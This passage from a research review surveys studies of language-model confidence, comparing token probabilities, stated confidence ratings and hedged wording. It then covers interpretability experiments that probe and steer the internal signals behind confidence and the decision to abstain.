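The early studies differed in their models, questions, prompts and measures, so it's hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences by keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same while varying how they read the token score.

The researchers took their prompt from Tian and colleagues, which asks for a short guess and a probability. Asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model might write "Guess: Nouakchott" and "Probability: 0.9". The researchers then put "Nouakchott" after some other text, ran the model over the whole passage without generating any text, and read the probability it gave to each token of the answer. The token score was the geometric mean of those probabilities.

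The experiment used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from the exam collection MMLU. Each of the 20 combinations of the five models and four datasets had between 734 and 1,155 answers.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
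| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| The question in the user's message; the reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| The request for a guess and a probability; the reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The stated confidence did not change, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702 and its ECE at 0.433. Someone comparing the two measures would therefore find that stated confidence ranks answers better than the token score when using the plain question (AUROC 0.702 against 0.568), but worse when using the confidence prompt (0.702 against 0.757), even though the answers are the same.

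The averages in the ECE column are similar for the two prompts, but the token scores differed greatly. After the plain question, the mean token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, so the score was underconfident. After the confidence prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. ECE can be similar in both cases because it measures how far scores are from accuracy, not whether they are above or below it. Which prompt gave better calibration depended on the model's accuracy. Token scores were better calibrated after the confidence prompt in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

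To see how much this affects comparisons, Kim and Kang measured the gap between the ECE of stated confidence and the ECE of the token score in each setting. With the plain question, the gap averaged 0.304 in absolute value, and switching to the confidence prompt changed it by an average of 0.287 in either direction. In eight of the 20 settings, the switch also changed which measure had the lower ECE, counting only settings where the 95% interval excluded a tie under both prompts. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the average change was 0.189, and the better measure again changed in eight settings.

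The token score's AUROC rose in all 20 settings. Since AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, the prompt must have changed how the token score ranked the answers from least to most doubtful.

### Which part of the prompt matters

Kim and Kang added the parts of the confidence prompt one at a time and found that the request for a probability hardly changed how the token scores ranked the answers. With a reply that opened with "Answer:", the AUROC was 0.549 after the question alone and 0.722 after they added an instruction to give only a short guess. When they added the request for a probability as the last step before a reply opening with "Guess:", the AUROC changed by only 0.002, though the mean token score rose from 0.663 to 0.732.

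The competition between wordings probably explains much of this. An assistant asked a bare question often replies in a full sentence, so "Nouakchott" is an unlikely first word even if the model would go on to name Nouakchott. Telling the model to keep its guess short removes many of the alternative wordings, so the token score depends more on which city the model would name and less on how it would word the reply.

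A multiple-choice version of the experiment fits this explanation. Both prompts in that version asked for a single letter, and the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average, with no flips. The ECE gap moved by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B. Kim and Kang themselves don't attribute the effect to any single part of the prompt, because the change from adding each part depends on the order in which they add them.

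A selection effect can also raise token scores. The researchers had each model answer the same questions under a prompt that didn't ask for a probability, which often produced a different string. After the plain question, the two sets of answers had almost the same average token score. After the confidence prompt, the answers written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher. Part of a high token score may therefore reflect only that the software selected that string under that prompt, by taking the most probable token at each step.

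The main result also held in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where the AUROC of the token score rose in only nine of 20 settings, although many of their answers were not in the requested format and had to be excluded. Other ways of computing ECE changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average. A stricter rule for marking answers correct changed it by 0.181 when the token score came from the plain question, and by 0.005 when it came from the confidence prompt.

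### What "internal confidence" could refer to

The average token score for the same answers from the same models was 0.149 or 0.732, depending on the text that preceded the answers, even though that text gave the models no new information about Mauritania. Researchers often call the token score the model's internal confidence, in contrast to its stated confidence. That term suggests a single value that the model has before anyone measures it. Anyone who applies it to one of these two averages has to explain why they chose that one, and Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral.

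It seems best to measure the token score under the prompt the model was answering. The model gave the answer only under that prompt, and the token score ranked answers best there. This was also true of answers written without a request for a probability, whose AUROC was 0.775 under their own prompt, 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the plain question. Kim and Kang recommend using the original prompt, which is a sensible choice if a developer wants a model to withhold doubtful answers.

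But choosing this context means the figure depends on both the model and the prompt. If a user rewords the question, the figure can change, and a threshold that worked under one prompt may fail under another. When people speak of how confident somebody is that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, they don't usually mean something that depends on how the question is worded.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the network contains a more stable estimate of whether it is right, and that the token score measures that estimate poorly.

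### Stated confidence in supplied answers

This comparison held stated confidence fixed, but measuring stated confidence also has problems. In another part of the study, Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and let the model produce only the probability. This resembles P(True), except that the model writes a number. They didn't tell the model who had written the answer.

Many correct answers to trivia questions have several accepted forms. On average, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's main form of an answer than in another correct form. The difference disappeared when the two forms were identical. The main form matched 77% of the models' own correct answers, while the alternative matched 18%. Stated confidence thus seems to depend partly on whether a correct answer has the expected wording, which was supposed to be a weakness of token scores.

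The models also had trouble distinguishing correct answers from plausible wrong ones, which the researchers took from other models' attempts at the same question. Correct answers received only 0.056 more confidence on average. The correct answer received more confidence than the wrong one in only about a third of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 0.183 when the researchers supplied the correct answer to a different question.

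When a model had got a question wrong, it stated 0.044 more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence in its own wrong answer as in the correct one. The model had no information about who wrote the supplied answer, so Kim and Kang suggest that it may be agreeing with its own belief rather than favouring itself as an author. Either way, someone who pastes a chatbot's answer back into the same chatbot and asks how likely it is to be right gets a weak check, because the model tends to rate its own mistakes about as highly as correct answers.

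### Association, closeness and calibration

Even with a fixed protocol, agreement between the two measures can mean different things. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three tests. Association is whether the stated confidence tends to be higher on questions where the model's probability is higher. Closeness is whether the two numbers are similar. Calibration of the stated confidence doesn't involve the model's probabilities.

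The researchers tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model chose an answer and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They compared this rating with the probability of the chosen option, normalised over all the options.

The average correlation between the two measures on individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A relationship that weak would account for less than 2% of the variation in stated confidence. The correlation rose to 0.483 when the researchers first averaged each measure for every combination of model, task and prompt. Much of this correlation arose because base models tended to have low values on both measures, while instruction-tuned models tended to have high values on both. Among the instruction-tuned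 models alone, the correlation between the averages was almost zero. The correlation for individual questions is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches models to follow requests, had different effects on the three tests.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with option probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
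| Distance from option probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On the other two measures they were significantly worse. (It's a coincidence that 0.287 appears here as well. Zhang and colleagues give it as a level of calibration error, whereas in Kim and Kang's study it is a change in the gap between two errors.)

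An invented example shows why closeness alone says so little. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two right.

| Answer | Option probability | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | Right |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | Wrong |
| C | 0.93 | 0.95 | Wrong |
| D | 0.93 | 0.90 | Right |

The two measures differ by less than 0.05 on average, but only because both stay near the top of the scale. Their correlation is 0, and each has an AUROC of 0.5, so neither helps to find the wrong answers.

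Suppose another four answers have option probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and stated confidences of 1.00, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75. The two measures differ by more than 0.5 on average but are perfectly correlated. If the first two answers are right and the others wrong, both measures score the right answers above the wrong ones, but a reader who took the 75% literally would be badly misled.

Good calibration can be just as uninformative if every answer gets the same confidence. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through the GSM8K problems, it gave 100% confidence to every answer. It got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064.

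Stated confidence scores that bunch near the top of the scale can explain much of the weak correlation, since a measure that barely varies can't vary with another one. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel, in which many different probabilities end up as the same 9 or 10. In their regressions, a wider spread of stated confidence was associated with a higher correlation between the two measures, but also with larger differences between them, so getting a model to use more of the scale wouldn't necessarily make its figures more accurate. These results are correlational, so they don't show what would happen if a developer changed the spread.

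The correlation between stated confidence and option probability also doesn't show whether the stated confidence is right. On one task, where models chose humorous alterations of names, the two measures agreed unusually well but accuracy was low. The researchers suspect that both measures reflected how familiar a name looked.

Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text before the question all raised the models' stated confidence and reduced its correlation with the option probabilities. Instructing the models to reflect the probabilities in their final layer didn't significantly improve the correlation. A model can produce text that fits such an instruction without being able to read those probabilities.

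### Hedges as a measure of confidence

Most users don't ask for a number, so they have to go by the wording of the answer. In Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, the standard for good hedging is whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty, regardless of the truth. They define the faithfulness of an answer with one claim as

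faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by the wording. Another model, Gemini Ultra, estimated it, and its estimates for common hedges roughly matched those of people in a survey. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. If 12 of the 20 are compatible with "It is Nouakchott", and the wording has a decisiveness of 1, the gap between confidence and decisiveness is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.6. A hedge that readers take to mean about 60% would raise the faithfulness to 1.

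To compare models, the researchers averaged faithfulness at each level of confidence and weighted every level equally. A model that never hedges or hedges at random then scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the Gemini and GPT models of the time used no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure people and things, when the prompt asked it to hedge if uncertain. Adding worked examples of good hedging lowered its score to 0.53.

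These scores depend on how people understand hedges. A model could use "perhaps" unusually but consistently, and someone who learned its habits could then interpret it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For every hedge that a model used at least ten times, they calculated the average confidence of the sentences containing it, again measured by agreement with other sampled answers. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

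If a model had a private but consistent vocabulary, its "perhaps" would have about the same value on every dataset, and a different value from its "probably". Within one dataset, the averages predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with errors between 0.08 and 0.16, but the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the researchers applied the averages to other datasets. For many models, the value of a hedge also rose and fell with accuracy on the dataset, so the same word meant more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

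Different hedges also had similar average confidences. The researchers measured their spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Three hedges with average confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would have a coefficient of about 0.10. The models' coefficients ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, with Gemini 3.1 Pro among the lowest. This measure somewhat understates the spread for models that give consistent answers, because dividing by a high mean makes the coefficient smaller. Still, a reader can't learn much from a model's choice between two hedges if their average confidences are nearly the same.

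The order of the markers looked more stable. If one marker went with higher confidence than another on one dataset, it often did so on others, and most models had rank correlations of about 0.7 or more. But this stability mostly reflected the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The small Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, staying at about 0.78. For most of these models, then, it may be useful to notice whether an answer contains a hedge, but not to compare "likely" with "I think".

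The comparison with 2024 isn't entirely straightforward, because Liu and Cohan instructed the models to hedge when uncertain. Their results show how models hedge on request, but an assistant may not hedge at all when asked an ordinary question.

### Assertive prose

A paragraph can sound certain without a word like "definitely". Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, measured assertiveness across whole explanations. People rated how assertive 800 texts sounded, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict these ratings. They then had GPT-4 judge whether political statements from a fact-checking dataset were true or false, explain each verdict, and give an uncertainty score.

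The correlation between the assertiveness of GPT-4's explanations and what the study calls "internal certainty" was 0.3. This "internal certainty" was the score that GPT-4 had stated, rescaled using a separate set of examples. The researchers didn't use token probabilities or look inside the network. The correlation therefore shows only weak agreement between two things GPT-4 wrote, a number and an explanation, about how certain the verdict was.

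They also surveyed 467 people in the United States. The automatic assertiveness scores correlated fairly well with the survey ratings, at 0.59, but hardly at all with internal certainty, at 0.05. The survey's design lowered the correlation with certainty, because the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version while the certainty score stayed the same. Among the unaltered explanations, which were of medium assertiveness, the correlation was 0.14. Together with the 0.3 from the main dataset, this suggests that the two are related, but too weakly for a reader to judge GPT-4's stated confidence from its tone.

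### Reasoning models and hidden probabilities

The evidence on token scores comes mostly from short answers by open models much smaller than the leading commercial assistants. Kim and Kang didn't test models that reason in writing before they answer, and they ran Qwen3.5-9B with its thinking mode off.

Written reasoning would probably make the problem of context worse. Suppose a model works through some clues and ends with "so the library must have opened in 1911". When it then writes its reply, the token "1911" follows text that already contains the answer, so its probability may be close to 1 even if the reasoning was little more than a guess. Measuring how easily the model could have reached another year would require sampling the reasoning again as well as the reply. Measuring agreement among complete answers already includes this step. Liu and Cohan used that method, but they studied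 only hedges in final answers and left the uncertainty that models express while solving a problem to later research.

Outsiders can't measure token scores for many deployed systems. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing stated confidence on questions from the same task whose answers are known before relying on it. If nearly all the stated scores are 9 or 10, they advise against using them for fine distinctions. Stated scores that vary and tend to be higher for right answers can help rank answers, but not as literal probabilities.

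A small demonstration with GPT-4.1-nano, a commercial model, used majority voting over 16 sampled answers to each question and was right 73.1% of the time. When the model also rated its confidence from 0 to 10 and each vote counted in proportion to its rating, accuracy rose to 78.3%. Asking for a rating may have changed the answers themselves, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

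## Experiments on confidence inside the network

Token scores and stated confidence often disagree, but both are outputs and could be distorted readings of a single number inside the network. Such a number would determine which answer the model gives, how sure it says it is when asked, and whether it writes "is" or "might be". If a credence is an internal state, this number would also be a good candidate for one. Researchers who have a model's parameters can look for it.

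### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations as the model runs and watch how the output changes. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another and check what effect they have.

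A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may never use it. Steering and patching test whether the network uses it by changing the activations while keeping the input text the same.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a related debate about confidence in people. On a first-order account, the same evidence produces both the choice and the confidence in it. Someone deciding whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right builds up evidence for one side, and their confidence is how strongly the evidence favoured that side. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a further evaluation of the choice, which uses partly different signals. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) explain in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that only a second-order system can commit to an answer and then recognise that it is probably wrong, because in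 a first-order system the evidence that produced the wrong answer also produced the confidence in it.

The first-order account implies that a language model's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. If that were right, the model's confidence would be a single number, and token scores would measure it fairly directly.

### A signal that forms just after the answer

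Kumaran and colleagues tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break. It then gave instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

In this kind of network, the activations at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The line break comes before the text mentions a rating, so the activations there can't depend on that mention. The researchers could therefore test whether the network works out its confidence at the final colon, by going back over the question and answer, or has already done so at the line break and only retrieves the result later.

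The researchers first found a direction in the activations that separated answers with high stated confidence from answers with low stated confidence. Steering along this direction at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token immediately after the line break had no effect on it.

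The patching experiment replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, so the network could not assess the answer. High ratings dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back part of the rating, and restoring them at the final colon in a late layer brought back nearly all of it.

The activations at the line break after an answer might still have carried the answer's content rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied these activations from a run with a low confidence rating into a run with a high one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the second run stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings caused some disturbance, but not these shifts up and down.

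Another experiment blocked the routes by which the network moves information between tokens. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed only about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. In a version with a very short prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21%. This effect is real, but most ratings did not change, so the network must have other ways to arrive at them. With the original prompt, the same cut had no effect, and the researchers suggest that the information had travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. They regard retrieval from the line break as the main mechanism in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

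It is less certain that the signal forms in ordinary conversations, because the prompt opened by announcing a question and an answer that the model had given before. That sentence doesn't mention confidence, but it could lead the model to check the answer.

The first-order account fits these experiments poorly. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained 38%, apparently on top of that 10%. The researchers also steered the activations at the last token before the answer, which directly determine the answer's first token, and the ratings didn't change. Token scores depend on the surrounding prompt, so scores measured in another context might have explained more than 10%, but that couldn't explain why steering at that position had no effect.

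Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model carries out a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

All six researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, but they found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company. Results were similar in all but one test for Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers. Erasing the activations at the line break had little effect on this model, because information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning.

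### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. This would explain how stated confidence could contain something that token probabilities lack without adding information about correctness.

The design comes from experiments on rodents. An animal chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. Giving up early suggests that it wasn't sure of its choice. In the language model version, the model first answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence. During this phase, the model isn't told about withholding answers. In the second phase, it sees its answer again and must either commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user will receive the answer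 if the model commits and "I don't know" if it abstains.

Each confidence score can then predict two things about the same answer: whether it was right and whether the model later committed to it. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Here the AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model gave has a higher score than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. If it is 0.80 and the AUROC for correctness is 0.65, the gap is +0.15.

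Four models that don't reason in writing (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) each answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. The token score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, adjusted with a temperature fitted on other questions.

| Confidence score | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in ten classes | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, as a number | +0.20 |
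| Calibrated token score | +0.018 |

The figure for numerical ratings excludes Gemma 4 on one test, where it rated more than 98% of its answers at 100. Stated confidence was a better predictor of what the model would do than of whether it was right. The token score predicted both about equally well.

This doesn't yet show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness, because a large gap could just mean that the model uses its ratings to decide when to abstain. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 50 and commits to all the others. Its ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if they reflect only a noisy estimate of correctness. If their AUROC for correctness is 0.65, the gap is +0.35.

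Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that a linear fit to the token score could explain, and tested the remainder. If two answers have the same token score but the model rates one at 95 and the other at 75, the first has the higher remainder. If stated confidence were only the token score's estimate of correctness with random noise added, the remainder would predict nothing.

| What remains of | After removing what it shares with | AUROC for abstention | AUROC for correctness |
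|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (classes) | Token score | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token score | Stated confidence (classes) | 0.63 | 0.69 |

These results are medians over the eight combinations. After controlling for the token score, stated confidence still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. After controlling for stated confidence, the token score predicted both. So when two answers have the same token score, the model is more likely to commit to the one it states more confidence in, but that answer is no more likely to be right.

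The test uses the token score as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. That seems reasonable for these models, since the token score was the better predictor of correctness throughout. It works less well for models that reason in writing, because their uncertainty is mostly in the reasoning. Stated confidence still had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of four such models and four tests, with a median of +0.16. But in four of the seven combinations that had a token score, stated confidence picked out right answers better than the token score did.

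Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had received the second prompt. One probe predicted the later decision to commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which predicted whether the answer was correct, reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared once the model had answered.

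The answers fell into two clusters along the direction that best predicted whether the model would abstain, with few in between. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and the model later abstained in 15.3% of cases. This pattern looks more like a decision nearly made before the model is asked for it than like a degree of confidence.

Steering the model's activations provided some evidence about what causes it to abstain. For Gemma 4, Kumaran split the activation direction for stated confidence into a part shared with the direction for token scores and an unshared part. Pushing the activations towards low confidence along the unshared part made the model abstain more often. Steering along the unshared part of the token-score direction also changed how often it abstained, so at least two separable signals can influence the decision. In Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to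 split this way, so the result comes from only one model and 200 test questions.

### Self-evaluation and readiness to commit

The two Google DeepMind studies seem to describe the same signal differently, the first as an evaluation of the answer and the second as readiness to commit to it. These descriptions are compatible because an evaluation can guide behaviour even when it is wrong. For example, someone who is sure they locked the front door won't go back to check, even if the door is unlocked. Their stated confidence would be a much better predictor of whether they go back than of whether the door is locked.

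Kumaran accepts this. A poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and the paper describes the state after the answer as a self-evaluation organised more around the coming decision than correctness. It compares this with second-order accounts of people, in which reported confidence also draws on cues such as how easily an answer came to mind. It is unknown which cues a language model uses.

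The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the consequences of a mistake change. If mistakes become more serious, readiness to commit to an answer should fall, but an estimate that the answer is 70% likely to be right should not. Kumaran tried the second prompt with and without a caution, and the models abstained less often without it. The models had already given their ratings by then, so this result can't show which description is correct. It would help to announce a penalty for wrong answers before asking for the rating.

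### Directions for accuracy and for stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two probes in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts, and the other to predict the confidence it would state. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions u and v measures how similar they are:

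cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Both probes worked, so the network contained information about its likely accuracy and about the confidence it would state, but in nearly perpendicular directions.

Perpendicular directions can still give related readings. If activations had only two numbers, and one probe read the first while another read the second, the probes would be at right angles. But if the two numbers always rose and fell together, the probes would rank every answer the same way. Miao and Ungar tested for this by deleting the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. When they instead deleted the ten best directions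 for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its power. The two kinds of information therefore seem largely separate in this model.

How separate the confidence and accuracy directions look also depends on how one defines them. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 for a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the network treats signs of effort as signs of competence. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning that could have caused the reversal, although preparing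 to solve the problem might have.

They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of Mistral-7B from 0.351 to 0.033. They infer that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", meaning that the information is in the network but doesn't reach the stated number. But the probe was trained on thousands of marked attempts, and the model had no such record of its own results. Information that researchers can extract with an answer key may not be in a form that the rest of the network could use.

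The same caution applies to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. A probe on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for stated confidence. A table converting the stated numbers into calibrated ones might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement.

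In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, a probe did add information about which forecasts were right, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. Such probes may partly detect simple facts about the prompt. The forecasting prompts included news articles, and the 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles contained the answer but on only about 26–33% when they did not. A probe that only detected whether the answer was present would therefore predict accuracy well.

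The forecaster's internal estimate and its stated confidence were also related. The researchers removed an article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, then compared how a correctness probe and the stated probability responded. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and usually did so even when removing an article didn't change the written reasoning. The researchers had trained the probe only on whether forecasts were right, so this agreement suggests that the probe's estimate and the stated probability share some source.

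### Components that raise confidence

Some parts of a network seem to raise stated confidence regardless of how good the answer is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced each model's wrong answers with correct ones and compared how strongly the model favoured high confidence ratings over low ones before and after the replacement. Sometimes the preference for high ratings was much weaker with the correct answer, and the researchers used these cases to trace which components were responsible.

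A small number of components in the middle and late layers produced most of the effect. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also among the top ten for the other two sets. One might expect the important components to vary more with the subject if they assessed each answer on its merits. Zhao and colleagues think the components add a default level of high confidence.

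Weakening the components improved calibration over all the questions, not just the selected ones. On questions about mostly obscure people and things, steering reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, replacing the components' activations with fixed averages reduced it from 0.570 to 0.018. But a gentler steering setting, despite its higher ECE, had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The stronger intervention had probably removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones, leaving ratings that matched accuracy on average but were less useful for any one answer. The researchers describe the components as only part of the system that produces confidence.

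### Certainty as the default

The experiments so far concern ratings and decisions, but most answers include neither and can convey confidence only through their wording. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in Qwen3-4B, using stories in which logic alone determines how certain an answer should be. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the answer to "Is the pencil in the blue box?" is yes. If it rules out only the white box, the answer cannot be determined.

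The model handled the settled stories consistently. In the 300 stories that left the answer open, it often answered as if it were certain:

| How the model could express uncertainty | Share of open stories answered as certain |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| Replying "I don't know" | 27% |
| A rating below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The stories are the same in each row, so the differences come from the method. The 80% may overstate the problem, because the prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question without first having it answer, and a 5 could also mean the model was certain that the story doesn't settle the question.

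To find the mechanism, Mazzaccara and colleagues broke the activations down into features, patterns that are inactive most of the time and often have a recognisable meaning. A broad set of features that were active in both kinds of story produced wording that expressed certainty, and no features specific to that wording mattered much. Wording that expressed uncertainty depended on a small group of features that became active when the story left the answer open. When these features were too weakly active, the model wrote "is".

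They confirmed this by changing the features. Suppressing the 20 most important uncertainty features in stories the model had answered correctly reduced its use of uncertain wording from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing. Amplifying the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences.

Amplifying the same features turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", but moved only one of 241 ratings below 5. The model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those 241 cases, which may have been too high for the change to overcome, so the ratings could still depend weakly on these features. The study covers one small model with its written reasoning switched off.

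*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like the opposite default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. So the model answers a question about a famous athlete but declines the same question about an invented name. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the refusal can still be suppressed, and the model may make something up.

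The two defaults can coexist because they concern different decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to decide whether to attempt an answer about somebody it may have no information on. In the box stories, the prompt contains all the information, and the model has to choose between "is" and "might be". An assistant could refuse by default until it recognises a name and, once it starts to answer, write plain statements by default. A familiar name would then be enough to produce a sentence that sounds certain. This is a guess based on two different models, and the abstention test with the box stories fits it less well. Qwen3-4B also had to choose whether to answer in that test, and it still answered too often, though the stories contain no unfamiliar names that could have kept it refusing.

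### Which claims about a single quantity survive

Researchers changed the confidence rating that Gemma 3 gave by changing its activations at a point where the text had not yet asked for a rating. This makes it hard to maintain that nothing in the network underlies a stated confidence and that the model only imitates how people talk about being sure. That view is one of several possible meanings of the claim that a language model has no internal quantity corresponding to human confidence.

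The claim that a language model has a single internal confidence is trivially true if any internal number counts, because any probe turns activations into a number that one can call confidence. The claim is interesting only if the same number affects the model's answer, its confidence rating and its wording.

These experiments have not found such a number. The best candidate, the probability of the answer's tokens, explains little of the stated confidence in Gemma 3, and steering the activations that directly produce the answer leaves the rating unchanged. The state just after the answer does affect the rating, but it forms too late to have determined the answer. In Qwen3-4B, the features that control "might" barely change the numerical rating. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the studies measured all three outputs on the same answers in the same model.

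The quantities are partly related. Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance, token scores and stated confidence both help predict abstention, and the forecaster's stated probability moved with its internal estimate. These results fit a network with several overlapping signals, each influencing some outputs more than others, better than one with a single confidence signal or several independent ones.

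Language models could still resemble people even if no single quantity sets both their choices and their reported confidence. If a second-order account of human confidence is right, people don't have such a quantity either. The comparison would then depend on how accurate the second evaluation is and what information it uses. In these models, the part of stated confidence that token scores don't explain has so far predicted what the model will do, but not whether it is right.

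## How well the evidence supports a claim

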